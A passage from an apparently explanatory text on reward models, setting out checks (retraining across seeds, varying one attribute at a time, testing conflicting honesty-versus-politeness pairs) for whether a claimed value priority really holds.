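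A reader who saw only the final scores would have called all of these models politically balanced. That would be accurate for the survey questions as asked, but the reader would learn little about how the models respond to pressure. These results are averages over small groups of models based on one version of Llama, and Liu and colleagues didn't test reward models. Still, a reward model's score on a test of values is the same kind of average.

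### Checks on a claim about values

Suppose a developer reads a reward model's weights and claims that the model rewards honesty more than politeness. If the claim is only about this model, the developer needs to change the responses and see how the scores change. Retraining is unnecessary, because a second model could have different priorities without making the claim false. But if the claim is that the annotators value honesty more, or that any model trained on the data will learn this priority, it also has to hold after retraining.

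1. Retrain the model with several seeds and at least two starting models. Compare which response wins and the ratios between leads, since raw scores and weights can change for reasons that don't matter. Five runs that agree are helpful but not conclusive. If each run were equally likely to favour honesty or politeness, all five would still agree one time in sixteen.
2. Vary one attribute at a time. Write versions of the same response that differ in honesty but are equally polite, and then do the reverse. Include changes that should have no effect, such as ordinary rewording, to see how much the score moves anyway. An honest admission of uncertainty also makes a response longer, so compare it with a neutral addition of the same length. Repeat the test on different kinds of prompt.
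3. Test cases where the attributes conflict, such as a blunt but honest answer against a polite but misleading one. Use several degrees of each, because a model may prefer honesty when the lie is serious and politeness when it is trivial.

The last check is necessary because ordinary test pairs contain few conflicts. Suppose that honesty and politeness correlate 0.9 and that two reward models have the near-tied weights from the earlier example, with 0.62 on honesty and 0.18 on politeness in one model and the reverse in the other. If both attributes are normally distributed, the models will pick the same winner in about 92 per cent of random pairs. They can disagree only in the 14 per cent of pairs where one response is more honest and the other is more polite, and they will disagree on more than half of those. A test using only such pairs would separate the models quickly, while a small difference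 in overall accuracy could easily be mistaken for noise.

Selection makes these conflicts more common, as it did with cars and bullets. A developer can therefore also generate many responses to each prompt and have people read the response that each retrained reward model scores highest. If one model's top responses are honest and another's are merely polite, the data don't determine which quality takes priority, even if the two models are similarly accurate.
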